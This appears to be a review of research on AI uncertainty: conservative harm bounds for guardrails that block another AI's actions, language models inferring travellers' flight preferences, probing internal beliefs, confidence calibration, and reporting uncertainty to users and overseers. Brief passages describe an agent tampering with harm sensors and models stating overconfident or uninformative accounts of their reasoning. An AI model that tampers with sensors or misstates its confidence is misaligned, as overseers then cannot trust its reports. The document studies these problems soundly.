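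In practice, some theories are more probable than others, so the method needs a rule for which ones to count. It ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are five theories about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Fraction compared with α |
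|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 29% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 10.5% |
| D | 4% | 50% | 4.04% |
| E | 1% | 90% | 1% |

The method is cautious only if α is small. The posterior average chance of harm is 3.4%. With α at 1%, theories D and E both count and the bound is 90%. With α at 4%, D still counts but E doesn't, and the bound is 50%. With α at 10%, only the first three theories count and the bound is 2%, which is lower than the average.

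Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true probability of harm for any action. With 1,000 equally probable theories and δ = 5%, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.005%. The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior probability of zero, just as the bounds on loss fail when the prior excludes the true reward function.

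They tested the idea in a game with ten options, where any reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. When α was close to zero, the system rarely exploded, but it rejected almost every action and earned little. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a system that used the posterior average. The averaging system also avoided every explosion when its risk limit was strict enough. In this experiment, relying on the worst plausible theory had no clear advantage over averaging with a stricter limit.

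If the posterior is right, a principal needs the average over theories to weigh harm against benefit. The stronger argument for using the worst plausible theory is that the evidence cannot separate some theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two agree while the sensors work, so data collected then favours neither. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm and the second does not, averaging gives a lower estimate of that harm than the first theory does. Taking the maximum keeps the first theory's estimate, provided that α is small enough for that theory to count as plausible.

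Later proposals have mostly used a single estimated probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that rejects another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities conditional on such a premise can be undefined.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm too far above the risk from staying silent. The paper's main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. This probability is at most the largest share of such predictors among those with similar training loss, multiplied by how much training could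 increase that share. The paper argues that both factors are small but does not measure them.

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth, so it does not cover errors caused by a bad prior or too little data. They also require the predictor to become "epistemically cautious", meaning it rarely expresses confidence that the posterior does not support. For example, it should rarely put the probability of harm below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. A predictor that reported 3.4% for the five theories would meet this standard perfectly, but the overseer would not learn that theory D puts the risk at 50%.

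The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead keep a set of hypotheses without averaging over them, and choose the policy with the best worst case across the set. The paper argues that the posterior average may be the wrong thing to maximise when the truth might lie outside the model. The designer still has to decide which hypotheses belong in the set, and neither the average nor the worst case accounts for a danger that all of them leave out.

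A report to an overseer could give the average risk across the five theories (3.4%) and the risk under theory D (50%), and explain what theory D assumes. The overseer could then block the action until someone finds evidence for or against that theory.

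## Language assistants that infer a user's preferences and state their confidence

The systems in the previous section compute their bounds from an explicit posterior, but a language model that helps someone book a flight normally doesn't have one. Whatever it has inferred about the user exists only as patterns of activity in a neural network. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models infer what a user wants by comparing them with an assistant that computes the posterior exactly.

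### Learning a traveller's tastes in five rounds

A simulated user sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends a flight and then learns which one the user prefers. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

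The exact Bayesian assistant starts with a uniform prior over the user's possible preferences and rules out any that would have led the user to choose differently. It then recommends the best flight under the posterior mean.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
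| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, trained to imitate the exact assistant | 57% | 76% |

The exact assistant gained 23 points after the first round, while four of the eight untrained models gained two points or fewer. Neither thirty rounds of choices nor a prompt to reason step by step made much difference to Gemma. Even when the researchers gave it the exact assistant's posterior in words, it was right only 38% of the time, so part of its problem was turning known preferences into a choice. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so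 their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the exact assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the exact assistant's guesses than from the correct answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, whereas the exact assistant's guess depends only on the evidence so far. Mistakes alone do not help, since Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers made 40% of the correct answers wrong at random.

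The skill carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels rose from 37% to 66%, and its accuracy at recommending real products in a simulated web shop rose from 54% to 73%. An exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to write down for the shop, so imitation would be most useful there.

### What an imitator does not learn

The exact assistant uses its posterior only to update and to recommend. Suppose it is evenly split between a user who cares only about price and one who cares only about duration. On the scale that Qiu and colleagues used, three flights might be worth:

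| Flight | If only price matters | If only duration matters | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest and slowest | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Dearest and fastest | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| In between | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The assistant recommends the flight in between, which neither user would pick. This choice maximizes expected reward, but an accuracy test will always count it as an error. The exact assistant's 81% is therefore not a strict upper limit on accuracy, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as the best performance one could expect from any system.

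A reliable answer to "does price or time matter more?" would be worth 0.4 here. The exact assistant never asks, so a model trained to imitate it has no examples of asking. The model can learn to recommend as if it had a posterior without learning to ask questions, the behaviour for which a posterior is most useful.

All the assistants did worse with real users than with simulated ones. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights, and the choices matched the stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The models that had learned from the exact assistant now did better than the exact assistant, which the researchers see as a sign that language models are more robust to noise. But the exact assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single mistake permanently rules out the user's true preferences. A fairer comparison would use an assistant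 with a finite β, which would tolerate mistakes.

The untrained models started well with real people, whose tastes are fairly predictable, but did not improve from round to round. The training examples treated all 624 users as equally common, which probably weakened a useful prior. With human users, Bayesian training clearly beat no training for only some of the models.

### Looking for the posterior inside the model

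Good recommendations do not prove that a model represents uncertainty. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from this activity, to recover the exact assistant's probabilities for each preference. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards, and worked better on the Gemma model trained to imitate the exact assistant than on the one trained on correct answers.

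A network can contain information it never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's activity by blending in the average pattern from conversations where the user had, for example, a strong preference for low prices. If the model uses its belief, its recommendation should change in the same cases as the exact assistant's. The imitating model scored 0.77 on this test, where 0.5 is chance, and the other model scored 0.52. Small edits at a single position had no effect, which suggests the belief is spread over many words and layers.

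Finally, they fed the decoded beliefs into the exact assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the imitating model's agreement with the exact assistant only from 84% to 86%. The other model's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect. These results support the view that a model with no explicit posterior can acquire a working approximation to one, at least for a small task with a known correct answer. But in the tests by Qiu and colleagues, the imitating model levelled off as the user's choices became more informative, while the exact assistant kept improving.

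An overseer still could not read this approximation directly. The probability that the model gives to each flight reflects how predictable the exact assistant's recommendation is, so it can't be used as a measure of confidence about the user's preferences. A perfect imitator would put all its probability on the flight the exact assistant would recommend, even after one round, when that recommendation is right 58% of the time.

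Asking the model is not always better. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how much the user cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5, and computed recommendations from the answers. For the Gemma model trained by imitation, these recommendations were right 72% of the time, close to the 76% for its direct recommendations. For Qwen 2.5, trained the same way, the figures were 36% and 68%. An overseer who read Qwen's answers about the user would have learned almost nothing about the basis for its recommendations.

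### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Most research on models' stated confidence uses factual questions, where researchers can check the answers. In a preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, so subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would correct the average but worsen the underconfidence on those easy questions. One test asked the models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average stated chance was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%.

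ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

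That comparison is a harsher test than it looks, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, so a poor Brier score doesn't prove poor calibration. The evidence of poor calibration is stronger for the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on two of the four kinds of question.

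Later models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines how models answer questions from evidence they have to find. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. If a model states 98% almost every time, a developer can correct the average, but a user can't tell from the number which answers to check.

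According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

None of these tests measures calibration about a user's preferences. To measure that, a developer would have to hold back some of the user's later choices, ask the assistant to predict them, and compare its stated confidence with how often it was right. An assistant that is well calibrated on trivia might still do badly, since it might have a poor model of how people choose.

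### How people read an assistant's confidence

Even a well-calibrated assistant can mislead people if its wording does not convey how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be correct. Participants saw an explanation but not the probability the model had computed internally.

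When people read the models' ordinary explanations for their answers to multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, participants rated the correct one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

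The wording of an answer had a large effect on people's confidence in it. Their confidence was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a reason for an assistant that infers preferences to keep its justification short when it has little evidence.

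The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the ratings where it did. People's confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they told right from wrong answers more reliably. But their own answers to the questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so a warning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one.

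A user who reads "I am not sure you want the cheapest flight" is in a stronger position than the participants in the experiment, because the user knows whether they want the cheapest flight. An overseer who checks an assistant's work for thousands of other people doesn't know what each of them wants, and so is more like the participants. Users and overseers therefore need different things from a report.

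### Not knowing one person, and people who disagree

A single probability can also hide where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose 60% of users like short answers, 40% like long ones, and each user picks the kind they like 90% of the time. An ordinary reward model that pools their comparisons estimates that users pick the short answer 58% of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, a 90% interval for that share runs from about 57% to 59%. The estimate is precise, but it doesn't fit any individual user, since each one picks the short answer either 90% or 10% of the time.

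*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* separates the predicted share from the amount of evidence behind it. The method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* gives each comparison a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, with parameters

α = μ · τ and β′ = (1 − μ) · τ

where μ is the predicted share and τ the strength of the evidence. (β′ is a parameter of the distribution, not the rationality coefficient.) In the first section's example of two responses with nearly equal scores, τ would be 2 if nobody had compared anything like them and about 1,000 if a thousand people had split evenly. In practice τ also depends on how strongly training pulls the distribution towards the prior, and the method weakens that pull as the number of examples grows. An overseer should not read τ as a count of the evidence. Nor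 can a large τ show whether a 58% share comes from two opposed groups or from one group that can hardly decide.

Distributional preference learning takes a step towards this by learning how a response's reward varies across users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues explain in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the method estimates either the reward's mean and variance or a distribution over a set of reward levels. It can show that people disagree about long answers, but it cannot predict what a particular user wants.

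Their own method, variational preference learning, gives each user a hidden list of numbers z that stands for the user's type. One network turns a few of the user's comparisons into a posterior over z, and another predicts rewards for a given z. Training maximises

E[log P(choice | z)] − KL(posterior over z, prior over z)

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second keeps the posterior near the prior unless the user's comparisons justify moving it. The only extra data the method needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

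In the example, a new user starts with a 40% chance of preferring long answers. If they pick one long answer, the chance rises to 86%, and after a second it is 98%. The assistant learns more about this user from those two choices than from 10,000 choices by other people. Disagreement in the population becomes the prior for the individual user, and the assistant can resolve that uncertainty by asking them a question.

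If one answer has to serve everybody, as with a public notice, collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the two groups. Rewards learned from comparisons cannot settle this because they have no common scale across users. Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards their method learned for different users varied greatly in size, which made training harder. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing that scale is a decision about how much each person's preferences count.

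The method predicted preferences 10% to 25% better than existing methods on data where users disagreed. This fits the earlier robot experiments, where choosing which questions to ask did not help when one posterior was used for crowd workers with different tastes.

### What to put in the report

For the traveller who might care about price or about time, an assistant could report its uncertainty in several ways.

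| Form | Example | What the reader can check | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "There is a 50% chance that you want the cheapest flight." | How often such statements come true over many bookings | Set a level of confidence below which the assistant may not book |
| Interval | "You would pay between $20 and $150 to save an hour." | Whether the user's own figure falls inside | See whether the uncertainty matters for this booking |
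| Rival readings | "If price matters most, flight 1. If time matters most, flight 2." | Whether either reading is right | Pick one, or say that both are wrong |
| Question | "Does price or time matter more to you?" | Whether the question is relevant | Answer it |

A probability is the easiest form of confidence to audit but the least informative about a single booking, because the user cannot tell from "50%" what the assistant is unsure about. An interval is more useful if it covers something the user can judge, such as how much they would pay to save an hour. That amount is the ratio of two weights, so it does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the reward function. An interval for the reward itself does depend on that scale and would mean nothing to a traveller.

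Rival readings can help the user spot a fault in the assistant's model, an advantage the two numerical forms lack. A traveller who wants to avoid a particular airport will see at once that neither reading fits. A posterior over price and time could be narrow, and calibrated on other users, without including a preference about airports. But the assistant can list only a few readings, and a list of two may suggest that there are no others, so it should let the user answer "neither".

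A question gets new evidence, which no other form does unless the user replies. But it does not by itself show how unsure the assistant is or what it would have done without an answer, and it takes the user's time. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes abstaining as the safe but less helpful response to uncertainty, and asking as more useful but harder to build. Between the two it places diagnosis, where the system works out whether it lacks knowledge, lacks the ability to do the task or has received an ambiguous request. The user is likely to be the right person to ask only when the request is ambiguous.

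The studies with people cover only part of the table. Steyvers and colleagues tested phrases such as "I am not sure", but not numbers, intervals or rival readings. The 500 people in the flight study made choices but did not judge an assistant's account of its uncertainty. The earlier robot experiments had crowd workers answer questions, but measured what the system learned, not whether people found the questions worth answering. The case for rival readings therefore rests on an argument about what a reader could check, and still needs a test of whether people can use them to catch an assistant's mistakes.

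AI developers' standards vary widely in detail. As Michael and colleagues note, OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that it can make mistakes and tells them to check important information. That warning is the same for every answer, so it does not help users decide which answers to check. Google DeepMind's safety plan is more demanding because its calibrated AI judges, which ask for guidance, must produce both a confidence estimate that an auditor can check and a question that somebody can answer.

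An assistant could meet both needs by showing the traveller and the overseer different information. The traveller would see a short question, or two competing interpretations of what they want with a flight for each. The overseer would see the probability the assistant assigned to each interpretation, the traveller's choice, and any reply that neither was right. After a few hundred bookings, the overseer could compare the probabilities with the choices. A rising share of "neither" replies would suggest that the assistant's model leaves out something people care about.
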